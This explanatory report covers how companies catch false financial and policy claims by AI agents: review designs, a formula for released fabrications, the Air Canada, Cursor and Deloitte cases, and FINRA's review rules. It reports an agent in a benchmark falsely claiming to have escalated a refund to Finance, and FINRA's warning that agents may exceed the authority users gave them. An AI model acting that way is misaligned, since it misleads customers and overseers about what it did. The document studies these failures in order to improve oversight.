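# Human review and live monitoring of financial and policy claims made by AI agents

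## False claims by AI agents and the points at which they can be checked

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, looking up records and calling other software as needed, whereas a basic chatbot produces one output for one query. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this difference makes agents harder to supervise, because they generate intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Companies use agents to handle customer queries, process refunds, recommend products and manage marketing campaigns, according to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The guidance holds a business responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee.

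AI agents sometimes tell customers things that are false. A language model writes by predicting the next likely word from patterns in its training data. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, argues that errors will persist as long as models work this way, even in systems that search for documents before answering. A fabricated claim, or hallucination, is a statement that an agent presents as fact but that its sources do not support. Fabricated claims matter most in consequential answers, which are those a recipient may act on by spending, claiming, forgoing or investing money, or may rely on as a statement of a rule.

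A company has several chances to stop a false claim made by an AI agent. Which of them work depends a good deal on the kind of claim.

### Three kinds of false claim

The clearest example of a false claim is an invented rule. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer to buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards, although the airline required the request before travel. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, a 2025 paper on support conversations, groups made-up processes, timelines and shortcuts with made-up rules. A reviewer can check whether a rule exists against the written policy, but needs the complete policy because a rule missing from one page may appear on another.

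That comparison does not catch a second kind of false claim. A legal analysis on Mondaq points out that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly to a particular customer. To notice this, the checker needs both the policy and the customer's record, and has to work through the case again.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated bank with 698 policy and product documents. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it. Even when given exactly the documents each task needed, the best model completed 39.69% of the tasks. A task counted as complete only if the bank's database ended in the right state, so the score covers wrong actions as well as wrong statements. The result dates from March 2026, and newer models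 have come out since.

The third kind is a wrong or unsupported figure, such as a fee, a refund amount, a deadline or a company's revenue. A figure is wrong if it contradicts the record and unsupported if there is no record behind it, even if it happens to be correct. Figures are often easy to check, but an agent may have copied a number from the wrong year or calculated it from two others. The checker then has to find the inputs and redo the calculation.

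AI agents may distort real evidence more often than they invent claims. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports on the deployed version of a support agent that answers questions about a referral program. An automatic judge found distorted evidence in 8.0% of the agent's text answers and outside knowledge in 0.8%. These results cover one company and one narrow subject, but they suggest that checking only for nonexistent rules would miss many false claims.

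### Why the wording gives no warning

A reader can't tell from grammar or tone whether "You can return the headphones within 30 days" or "You can return the headphones within 14 days" matches the policy.

Asking a model how sure it is does not help much in identifying false claims. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models gave to correct and to incorrect answers. A model rated some wrong answers close to zero when a user proposed them, but as high as 60% when they appeared as its own.

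Readers add to the problem because they rely even more on plain statements with no marker of doubt than on emphatic ones, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), and models mostly produce plain statements. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised errors less well as answers became more fluent and plausible. Shao, however, writes that whether hallucinations are especially persuasive still needs empirical testing.

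The material a company shows next to an AI agent's answer can have some effect on how much people rely on it. In a controlled experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. A link to the policy page is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, but only if someone opens it. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

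Employees whose job is to check answers face the same difficulty. They may accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias, and a well-written draft makes this more likely.

### One refund question, from customer to reply

Suppose that a customer bought headphones five weeks ago, one side has gone silent, and the customer asks the shop's agent whether a refund is possible and how much it would be. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automatic judges for agent behaviour, sets out what a retailer's refund agent must do with such a request:

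1. verify who the customer is;
2. look up the order;
3. read the refund policy for that item;
4. confirm eligibility before moving any money;
5. refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised;
6. escalate if the customer is not eligible;
7. pass on only details that come from the request or from earlier results;
8. reply, asserting only what those results support.

An agent that skips the third step may invent a rule. One that reads the policy but gets the fourth step wrong misapplies a correct rule, and an error at the fifth step produces a wrong figure. These errors look alike by the eighth step, because each is now a sentence in a polite reply.

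Escalation can happen earlier than the other checks. The system passes selected questions or answers to a person and handles the rest itself. The shop might send every question about faulty goods to staff before the agent drafts a reply, or let the agent draft replies and pass on only the doubtful cases. Where to set the threshold for doubt depends on queues and staffing as well as accuracy. Only the selected customers have to wait, but the wait may be long. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will give companies with revenue above $500 million 15 minutes to connect the customer to a human agent or arrange a return call. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in* describes the duty as a good-faith effort, with an appointment within one business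 day as the alternative.

Escalation can prevent all three kinds of error, but only in the cases selected for it. A confident fabrication about an ordinary-looking order is not escalated. The agent can also fabricate the escalation. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a refund-desk test in which the customer demands far more than the agent may grant. In one of the wrong replies, the agent falsely claims to have passed the request to Finance, leaving the customer to wait for a decision that nobody is making.

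A live monitor works later, while the agent is producing the answer or just before the system sends it. It automatically checks the text and can block, change or flag it. This adds a little to each answer's latency, the time between a request and its response. Average latency can hide long delays. If a monitor takes 0.4 seconds on nine requests in ten and 6 seconds on the tenth, the mean is just under one second, but many customers will have given up on the slow requests. Engineers therefore often report p95 latency, the delay that 95% of requests do not exceed, which is 6 seconds in this made-up example. If the customer sees words as the model writes them, a monitor that reads the finished answer can't check the text before the customer sees it, so the system has to hold back at least one sentence at a time until the monitor has checked it.

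The monitor can stop claims that don't match its evidence, such as an amount missing from the order record or a time limit that contradicts the policy. To catch a misapplied rule, it also needs the customer's record. If the policy page is out of date, the monitor will approve a false answer that matches the page.

In pre-release review, a person must approve each reply just before it goes to the customer, so every customer waits for a reviewer to become free and read the reply. In principle, the reviewer can stop all three kinds of error. They can also stop a reply based on the outdated page if they happen to know that the policy has changed.

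*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that began with approval and then moved to escalation. At first, support operators approved or corrected each important step that the model proposed, and they accepted only 50.81% of its chat messages. The team examined rejected proposals of every type and attributed 37.2% of them to operator preferences or optional steps, so the acceptance rate is not evidence that operators caught fabrications in the other half of the messages.

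The company then trained a second model on those decisions to judge which steps could go ahead without a person. Operators spent an average of 139 seconds per customer with this system, compared with 227 seconds when human operators worked alone. In a separate comparison within the new system, removing a compulsory final confirmation cut the time from 188 seconds to 150, a 20% reduction (the paper gives 25%). Blind grading found no significant difference in how correctly the cases ended. However, the grading covered the handling of whole cases, so it does not show how many fabricated claims the final confirmation had been stopping.

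In expert sampling, people grade a sample of replies that have already been sent, to measure the error rate and correct the system. This doesn't delay replies, and it can prevent the same mistake from recurring, but it comes too late for the customer with the broken headphones unless the shop sends a correction. For refund agents, the CMA recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review exchanges, check time limits and amounts due, and have the prompts or workflows changed quickly if something is wrong.

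Sampling also provides an estimate of the overall rate of false claims, which the other designs do not. A reviewer's log records only the false claims the reviewer caught. Grading a random sample of all answers can also find those the reviewer missed, but the estimate will be too low if the graders miss some as well. If the true rate of fabrications is 2% and graders recognise 70% of them, they will report a rate of 1.4%.

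### How many false claims get out

A short formula ties these pieces together:

fabricated claims released = N × p × (1 − s × c)

If a system gives N answers and a share p of them contain a fabricated claim (one each, for simplicity), there are N × p fabrications. The system sends a share s of these to reviewers, who identify a share c of the ones they see. This share c is their catch rate, also called recall. Review therefore stops a share s × c of all fabrications from reaching customers. The same formula applies to a live monitor that reads and can block every answer, with s equal to 1 and c as the monitor's catch rate.

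In a hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 answers (2%) contain a fabrication. Reviewers spend three minutes on each answer and catch 70% of the fabrications they see.

| Answers reviewed | s | Caught | Released | Reviewer hours | Minutes per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, well selected | 60% | 84 | 116 | 50 | 36 |
| 1,000, at random | 10% | 14 | 186 | 50 | 214 |
| All 10,000 | 100% | 140 | 60 | 500 | 214 |

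With good selection, reviewers catch six times as many fabrications per hour as they do with random selection. But with s at 60%, 80 fabrications would go out without being reviewed, so even a perfect reviewer could not catch them. If reviewers read every answer, they would still approve 60 fabrications by mistake. Reviewing all 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 takes 450 more hours and catches 56 more fabrications, or about eight hours for each one.

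Three minutes is a fairly generous allowance for a reviewer. The human operators whom Borovkov and colleagues timed spent 227 seconds on a customer's whole case, so a busy support desk would probably allow less than three minutes for review, which might lower the catch rate.

The formula leaves out the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct claims that a reviewer or monitor wrongly flags. At a rate of 5%, reviewers of the 1,000 selected answers would flag 84 answers correctly and 44 wrongly. Reviewing all 10,000 would produce 140 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, so most flags would be mistakes. Each mistake means that someone delays or rewrites a correct answer. Some developers deliberately accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer errors. Stoianov and colleagues tuned an offline checker of human operators' replies this way. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90% of the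 claims that lacked full support, but about a third of its flags were wrong.

The formula also treats c as a constant, which is doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. If reading all 10,000 answers lowered the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 50%, the company would release 100 fabrications instead of 60. That would be only 16 fewer than the 116 released under the selective design, and the review would have taken ten times as many hours.

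A review design's success depends on how well it selects false claims for review and how well the reviewer recognises them. A company cannot measure either from its record of catches. It has to grade answers that nobody flagged, or plant false claims and count how many are caught.

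## Air Canada, Cursor and Deloitte: false claims that reached their readers

A company that doesn't measure what its checks miss may learn of a false claim from its readers, as Air Canada, the software company Anysphere and the consultancy Deloitte did. At Air Canada and Anysphere, an automatic system answered a customer with no employee in between. Deloitte's case involved no live agent. Its consultants wrote a report partly with a language model, signed it off and delivered it to a government department. People had several chances to check the text, but the false claims still got through.

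### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, reproduces this part of the reply from a screenshot.

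The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's policy page, which correctly said that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, C$845.38 for the flight back. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt phoned the airline to ask how large the discount would be, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when a customer had to apply. Because the call was about the price, Moffatt still believed the false answer after speaking to a person the same day it was given.

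Moffatt applied on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot's reply, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The decision does not record how many other customers received the same answer.

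The tribunal treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as airline and customer. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not.

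Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers summarised this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase that people often wrongly attribute to the airline. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but never gave the tribunal the text.

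The decision covers negligence only briefly. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not discuss any testing, monitoring or review that it might have done. Companies therefore cannot learn from this ruling which checks would count as reasonable care.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what the two flights had cost and what they would have cost at the reduced fare with taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

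The damages calculation contains two addition errors, which readers can find only by redoing the sums. Moffatt's claim correctly totalled the two tickets at C$1,640.36, but the tribunal mistakenly changed this to C$1,630.36. The decision also gives the reduced outbound fare, with its charges and tax, as C$474.23 instead of C$464.23. Without these errors, the damages would have been C$670.88, which is C$20 more.

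Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of software the chatbot was. The exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have used answers that staff had written in advance, although companies could already use language models by then. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as an AI hallucination, but the decision shows only that the answer was wrong.

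The kind of software affects which check would have worked best. A prewritten answer is the same for every customer, so reading it carefully once before launch, or grading one sample afterwards, could have corrected it for everyone. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so each version needs its own check.

The page linked in the chatbot's reply contradicted it in a short passage that was easy to find. A reviewer who opened the page before the reply went out would have seen the contradiction. A live monitor could also have found it by comparing the reply with the page or with a formal encoding of the fare rule. Escalation would have worked only if Air Canada had decided in advance to send bereavement questions to staff, and if the staff member had then mentioned the timing rule without being asked.

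### Liability for an agent's statements

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* has received a lot of attention but has little formal weight. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts in the United States, according to the Mondaq analysis. PYMNTS overstates the ruling by writing that it "established" companies' liability for what their AI systems tell people. The lawyer Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The reasoning may still persuade other courts because Rivers needed no special doctrine for AI and applied the same tests he might have applied to a misleading brochure.

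A company may argue that its chatbot had no authority to waive a fee or change a deadline. According to Mondaq, this may determine whether the contract changed, but the chatbot's statement can still mislead a customer who relies on it, even if the contract stays the same.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on a Syracuse University law journal's website, proposes going further and holding companies to their chatbots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, an agent's promise binds a business if the business's own conduct gave the customer good reason to think the agent could make it. Air Canada would then have had to honour the chatbot's false 90-day rule. For Moffatt, the result would have been much the same, since the tribunal awarded roughly the discount the chatbot had promised. The difference could be larger where a chatbot promises something generous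 to a customer who has not yet spent anything.

Companies often warn that automated answers may contain errors. Mondaq expects such a warning to protect a company less when the chatbot works inside a customer's account, states a specific deadline without qualification and makes human help hard to reach. A link to the correct policy may not protect the company either, as Air Canada found.

Some false statements are about what the company has done rather than what its rules are. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a customer's notice of an error can require the bank to start a set procedure. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit, a formal notice of a billing error generally has to be in writing and reach a designated address within 60 days after the creditor sends the first statement with the error. Mondaq raises the possibility that a chatbot tells a customer it has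 opened a dispute when it hasn't, and the customer then misses the deadline. Checking that message against the company's policy would not reveal the error, so a reviewer would have to look for the customer's case in the dispute system.

Companies can now insure against some of the losses these false claims cause. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through a startup called Armilla, for court claims by people harmed by an underperforming AI product. Insurance covers the loss but doesn't correct the false answer, so the company still needs a way to find it.

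### Cursor's one-device rule

A false rule can also lose a company customers without a court case. In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI programming assistant, noticed that it logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customer support answered a question about this with an email from "Sam", a bot, which said the logouts were expected under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, but the email presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, according to eWeek.

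A user posted about the problem and the reply on Hacker News and Reddit. Other customers believed the rule was real and objected to it, and some threatened to cancel. Anysphere co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that customers could use Cursor on several machines. He blamed an incorrect response from a "front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

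It is hard to tell how much damage the email did. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* states only that the incident "reportedly" led to some, and neither gives a number.

The company afterwards began labelling AI replies to support emails, eWeek reported. This addresses the complaint that a bot had posed as a person. A label might also have made the first recipient more suspicious of Sam's explanation, but labelling a reply doesn't verify what it says. Goldman's article mentions no new review of replies before they are sent.

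The invented rule was particularly believable because the program really was logging customers out, and the rule seemed to explain why. Anyone who tested it by signing in on a second device would have thought they had confirmed it.

A support employee reviewing the draft might also have believed it. To reject the rule, the employee would have had to read the full subscription terms and find no device limit. To write a correct reply, they would also have needed to know about the bug, which probably meant asking a developer. A person who received the question through escalation would have had the same difficulty, but could at least have said they didn't know the answer.

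One kind of live monitor blocks a reply if it contradicts a company document. It would have let Sam's rule through if no document mentioned how many devices a customer could use. A stricter kind requires a supporting passage for every rule that the reply states, and it should have blocked Sam's email because no such passage existed. Either kind could have worked at Air Canada, since the policy page contradicted the chatbot. But the stricter kind will also block correct answers that nobody has written down, which may have included "this is a bug and we are working on it".

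The chance that expert sampling would have included a false reply depended on how many customers received it. If a company's experts grade a random 5% of its replies, a false answer sent to one customer has a 5% chance of being sampled. If 20 customers get it, the chance that at least one copy is sampled is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. By the time the experts grade it, all 20 customers have read it, and any of them may have posted it online.

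### Deloitte's welfare report

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework governs the penalties for people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. In December 2024, the government's employment department hired Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind the framework worked as intended. The fee was A$440,000, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025.

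Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report was, in his words, "full of fabricated references" and alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist, and cited an invented article by Carolyn Adams. It also attributed a quotation to the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on Australia's "robodebt" scheme of automated welfare debts, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders, but the orders contain no such paragraphs.

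The false quotation was about the law on who has to prove that a person owes a welfare debt, so an official or adviser could have relied on it.

#### How the errors got in

Deloitte had the department's permission to use AI tools to analyse computer code. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the firm's staff had also made undisclosed use of generative AI to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. Deloitte acknowledged that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

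Calling this work formatting may have been part of the problem. A program that completes a partial citation has to supply the missing title, year or page numbers, not just rearrange the details it was given, and somebody needs to check each addition as a factual claim.

#### What people checked before delivery

The best record of a check before delivery is an email dated 1 July 2025, three days before the report's final date. It appears in a separate set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). A department official listed twelve "initial formatting issues", nine about broken web links and three about page numbers. Under the schedule, the department then had until the end of the next day to send any other edits, and Deloitte had one day to deal with edits and formatting and remove the "draft" watermark.

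The citations for the invented books and article had no links, so clicking on links could not have exposed them. They also looked tidier than some of the real citations.

In a letter of apology in October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Because the report didn't get a thorough professional review, we can't use the case to estimate how many fabrications a careful reviewer would have caught, which would take experiments in which researchers know where the errors are. The case does show that a text can go through a consultancy, a client's formatting check and a formal sign-off without anyone looking up the works it cites.

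Each side may also have relied on the other. The department was paying for independent expert advice, so it had reason to expect the authors had read their sources.

#### What people missed after the warning

A journalist sent the department the first list of suspect references on 22 August. Deloitte sent corrections to those references the same day and assured the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist wrote again, this time about the false court quotation, which was in the body of the report. Deloitte's first check had evidently covered only the listed references, not the whole report.

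Some of Deloitte's corrections were unconvincing. Six footnotes had cited different pages of the same nonexistent book, attributed to Crawford. In its first reply, Deloitte replaced all six citations with one real chapter that she had co-written, but it gave no page numbers and did not explain how the chapter supported six separate statements. Checking that a source exists is much quicker than checking that it supports the claim, but people who rely on the report need the second check.

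The department checked the final report's 141 footnotes itself, marking each source in a spreadsheet as accurate or in need of review. More than 40 needed review, many for small faults such as a wrong date.

Even this check was inconsistent. Five footnotes gave the wrong number for the same ombudsman's report, calling it No. 3 of 2017 when it was No. 2. The spreadsheet flags three of them for review and marks the other two as accurate. Five footnotes are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they show that people looking for errors can catch one and still miss the same error elsewhere.

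Deloitte then reviewed the whole text under its chief risk officer's supervision and sent corrected versions on 26 September. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected, but the department had warned earlier that month that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis.

Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, or about 22% of the total. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) adds that the Finance Department, which oversees government suppliers, had also learned of the errors from the media. In December, officials were still examining whether Deloitte had breached the supplier code of conduct, and they could seek more money back, according to an Australian Financial Review article reposted by amediadragon as *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled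 report* (2025).

#### What a useful check would have cost

A proper pre-release review would have taken longer than checking a refund reply, but little time for an A$440,000 contract. The reviewer would have had to check Crawford's books against the publisher's catalogue, Adams's article against the journal's contents page and the quotation against the court's orders. At an assumed five minutes per footnote, looking up all 141 would have taken about 12 hours.

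A program that searches library catalogues could have flagged the invented works as the model produced them, much as a live monitor does. To catch the false quotation, it would also have had to search the orders for the quoted words, because *Amato* is a real case. Alternatively, the firm could have escalated every court quotation to a lawyer.

Sampling would have worked better for Deloitte than for Cursor, because someone can check part of a report before it is delivered. At least eight of the 141 footnotes cited works by Crawford or Adams that do not exist. A random sample of 20 footnotes would have had about a 72% chance of including at least one of the eight. Looking up 20 footnotes would have taken less than two hours at the same pace, and finding one invented work would have been reason enough to check the rest.

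## Rules that require a person to approve: FINRA and the model developers

Air Canada, Anysphere and Deloitte could largely decide who, if anyone, checked a text before it went out. US stockbrokers have less choice because their regulator, FINRA, has long required a qualified manager to approve much of what they publish for ordinary investors. In July 2026, FINRA proposed dropping that requirement, partly because of AI. The language model developers Anthropic and OpenAI have also written human review into the terms on which other companies may use their models.

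The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates broker-dealers, firms that trade shares, bonds and other securities for customers or for themselves. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Rule 2210 as it stands

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210) divides what a firm writes to investors into three classes by recipient.

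| Class | Recipients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 days | The firm follows its own written procedures, which need not cover every message before it goes out |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 days | A registered principal approves each one before use, with some exceptions |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | A principal reviews under the firm's written procedures, which need not cover every item before use |

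Institutional investors include government bodies, other FINRA members and retirement plans with at least 100 participants. Anyone who is not an institutional investor is a retail investor. Correspondence and retail communications differ only in how many retail investors receive them within 30 days. An email to 25 retail investors is correspondence, but it becomes a retail communication if the firm sends it to one more within that period.

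A registered principal is a supervisor registered for the kind of business concerned. FINRA explains in its FAQ on the rule that a principal registered only for investment companies and variable contracts may not approve material about a business development company, which is a different kind of investment vehicle. The approver should therefore know enough about the product to recognise a wrong statement about it.

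Some retail communications need no approval in advance. Firms may supervise posts in online interactive forums as they do correspondence. They may do the same with anything that neither makes a financial or investment recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services, such as a commentary on the day's market or a factual explanation of retirement accounts. This second exception matters for fabricated claims because an investor can lose money by believing a false statement about a withdrawal penalty, even if the statement doesn't promote anything.

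FINRA prohibits false or misleading statements in all three classes of communication. A firm may link to further explanation, but it may not rely on the linked page to correct a message that is false or misleading on its face, as Air Canada tried to do in its defence.

For each retail communication, the firm must keep a copy, the name of any principal who approved it and the date of approval. If no principal approved it beforehand, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. The firm must also keep information on the source of any statistical table or chart. An investigator can therefore find out who approved, prepared or distributed a false chart and the stated source of its numbers.

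### Which class a chatbot's reply belongs to

Suppose a customer asks a broker's AI agent what it costs to move an account to another firm. The agent replies that the fee is $25, but the fee schedule lists $75.

The agent has written to one retail investor, so its reply is correspondence and no principal has to see it first. FINRA's general rule on supervision, Rule 3110, still requires the firm to have written procedures for reviewing correspondence. According to FINRA, these must identify complaints, instructions, matters involving customers' money or securities, and subjects that other rules single out for review. If the firm doesn't read everything in advance, it has to train its staff in the procedures, document the training and follow up to make sure they comply.

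A firm could meet these duties by escalating sensitive subjects and having experts review a sample of the rest. Training employees does little to change what a language model writes, so a firm using a chatbot has to rely mostly on the follow-up.

The classification gets harder when many customers ask the same question. In May 2024, FINRA said in an answer on chatbots that their messages may fall into any of the three classes, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. It treats a seminar sales script as a retail communication if the firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors in 30 days. By analogy, a stock answer that a chatbot repeats word for word to 26 customers in that period would also be a retail communication. But an agent that writes a new reply each time might give 26 customers the same wrong fee in different words. FINRA's answer doesn't settle whether those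 replies are one retail communication or 26 pieces of correspondence.

Even if the message stating the false fee counted as a retail communication, it would probably not need advance approval, because it recommends no investment and promotes nothing. A person must approve a chatbot's message in advance only when it goes to more than 25 retail investors and also recommends or promotes something. A customer service agent's usual output, a reply to one person's question, does not require this approval.

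Rule 2210 also doesn't require a principal to read some much riskier messages before they are sent. If the agent tells one customer to move their savings into a particular fund, that is still correspondence. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which governs recommendations to retail customers, does apply to the advice.

The firm remains responsible in every case. FINRA holds firms to the same standards whether a person or an AI system writes the message, so stating the wrong fee breaks the ban on false statements even if the firm followed all its review procedures.

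### FINRA's advice on monitoring AI

For messages that nobody approves in advance, the firm depends on monitoring. *GenAI*, a new chapter in FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, lists practices that firms may want to consider. They include continuing to monitor prompts, responses and outputs, storing logs of them, and tracking which model version was in use and when. Firms might also have people review the model's outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

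Most other checks require the logs. Reviewers need a record of what an agent wrote to grade a sample of its answers, and they need the version history to tell whether a rise in errors began with a new model. FINRA leaves each firm to decide the sample size and the error rate at which it should stop using a tool.

FINRA defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. It also warns of models that misinterpret rules or policies and of inaccurate client or market data. A firm that followed its advice would therefore have to check answers against customer records as well as policy documents.

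FINRA lists several further risks of AI agents. An agent may act without human validation and approval, or go beyond the authority its user meant to give it. Its many steps can make an outcome hard to trace, and a general-purpose agent may not know enough about the industry. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a person "in the loop", how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them, but it doesn't call for a person to approve every action or answer.

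The most common use of generative AI among FINRA's members was summarising documents and extracting information from them, and firms had concentrated on internal work. Errors can still reach customers when an employee repeats a figure from a faulty summary. The employee may not realise that the figure came from a model and needs checking, much as Deloitte's staff treated completing citations as formatting.

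### The proposal to end mandatory approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, sets out a plan to abolish the general duty to approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures that determine which categories need a principal's approval in advance. In writing them, it should consider at least eight factors:

1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its employee is with it;
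2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepares the communication, including people paid to work on it and people who endorse it;
3. whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services;
4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company;
5. whether it appears to be tailored to a particular audience or person;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
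7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any earlier problems with the firm's or its employees' communications about those products, services or methods.

Most of these factors concern how much harm a bad communication could do, and fewer help predict whether it is false. A principal might see an agent's claim about a fund's five-year return, because performance data counts towards review, but an invented withdrawal deadline in a plain help message would raise little concern under most of the factors. None of them directly covers whether a language model wrote the text or whether an automatic check found a source for each claim, although firms may add their own factors.

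In the formula for released fabrications, a firm's choice of categories would determine s, the share of fabricated claims that reach a reviewer. A firm that chooses categories by product and audience could review many advertisements and still have a low s for routine messages.

The factor about the preparer's qualifications is awkward to apply to a language model. FINRA suggests that firms may look at the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool.

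A firm that stopped reviewing everything before first use would have to train its staff in the new procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. It would also have to keep evidence that it applied the procedures and show it to FINRA on request. These conditions closely follow the existing ones for institutional communications. Firms could still choose to approve everything before first use.

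Research reports for retail investors are an exception. A qualified principal or a supervisory analyst, who specialises in research, would still have to review them before first use. Under the current rule, these reports are also where firms may publish price targets, which are forecasts of what a share will be worth. A person would therefore still have to review any report whose price target relied on a fabricated revenue figure.

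Under the proposal, a principal would also have to approve any communication that the firm files with FINRA. Firms generally file material about specific funds within ten business days of first use, so the approval could come after investors had read it.

FINRA's proposal would also delete the requirement that a firm recommending a security in a retail communication offer to provide the investment information that supports the recommendation. It would remove several specific disclosures too, and rely on the general requirement that communications be fair, balanced and not misleading. An investor who doubted a figure in an AI-written recommendation could still ask for the evidence, but the firm would no longer have to offer it.

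### FINRA's reasons

The current rule requires approval for static social media posts but not for interactive ones. FINRA says the distinction has blurred and that risk depends on other things, such as whether a paid influencer is qualified to talk about investments.

AI raises a similar difficulty because a firm has to know how widely an AI-written message will spread, and whether it recommends or promotes anything, before it can tell whether the message needs approval. AI systems may also produce many messages very quickly. Some commenters told FINRA that requiring a principal to approve communications doesn't fit with the extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve them.

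Under that last argument, automatic monitors would take over part of the principal's work. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them. Whether a monitor can replace a principal depends on its catch rate and false alarm rate, and the notice gives neither. In the notice, FINRA asks firms to describe how they use AI to produce and check communications.

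FINRA also asks what makes it hard to supervise and record short factual messages that software sends without human involvement, including account balances, order updates and margin notifications (notices about borrowing against an investment account). These messages contain no sales talk, but a customer might sell shares because of a wrong margin notice.

In the notice, FINRA predicts that firms will save principals' time, especially if they publish a lot, and will spend more on procedures, training and surveillance. The saving could be substantial because reviewing everything is expensive. FINRA concedes that some communications may get less oversight but does not expect "any material loss of investor protections", partly because the standards for content stay the same. That is a weak reason for confidence, because the standards prohibit false statements but don't help firms find them,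 and the proposal changes how firms look for them.

### What FINRA's filing records show

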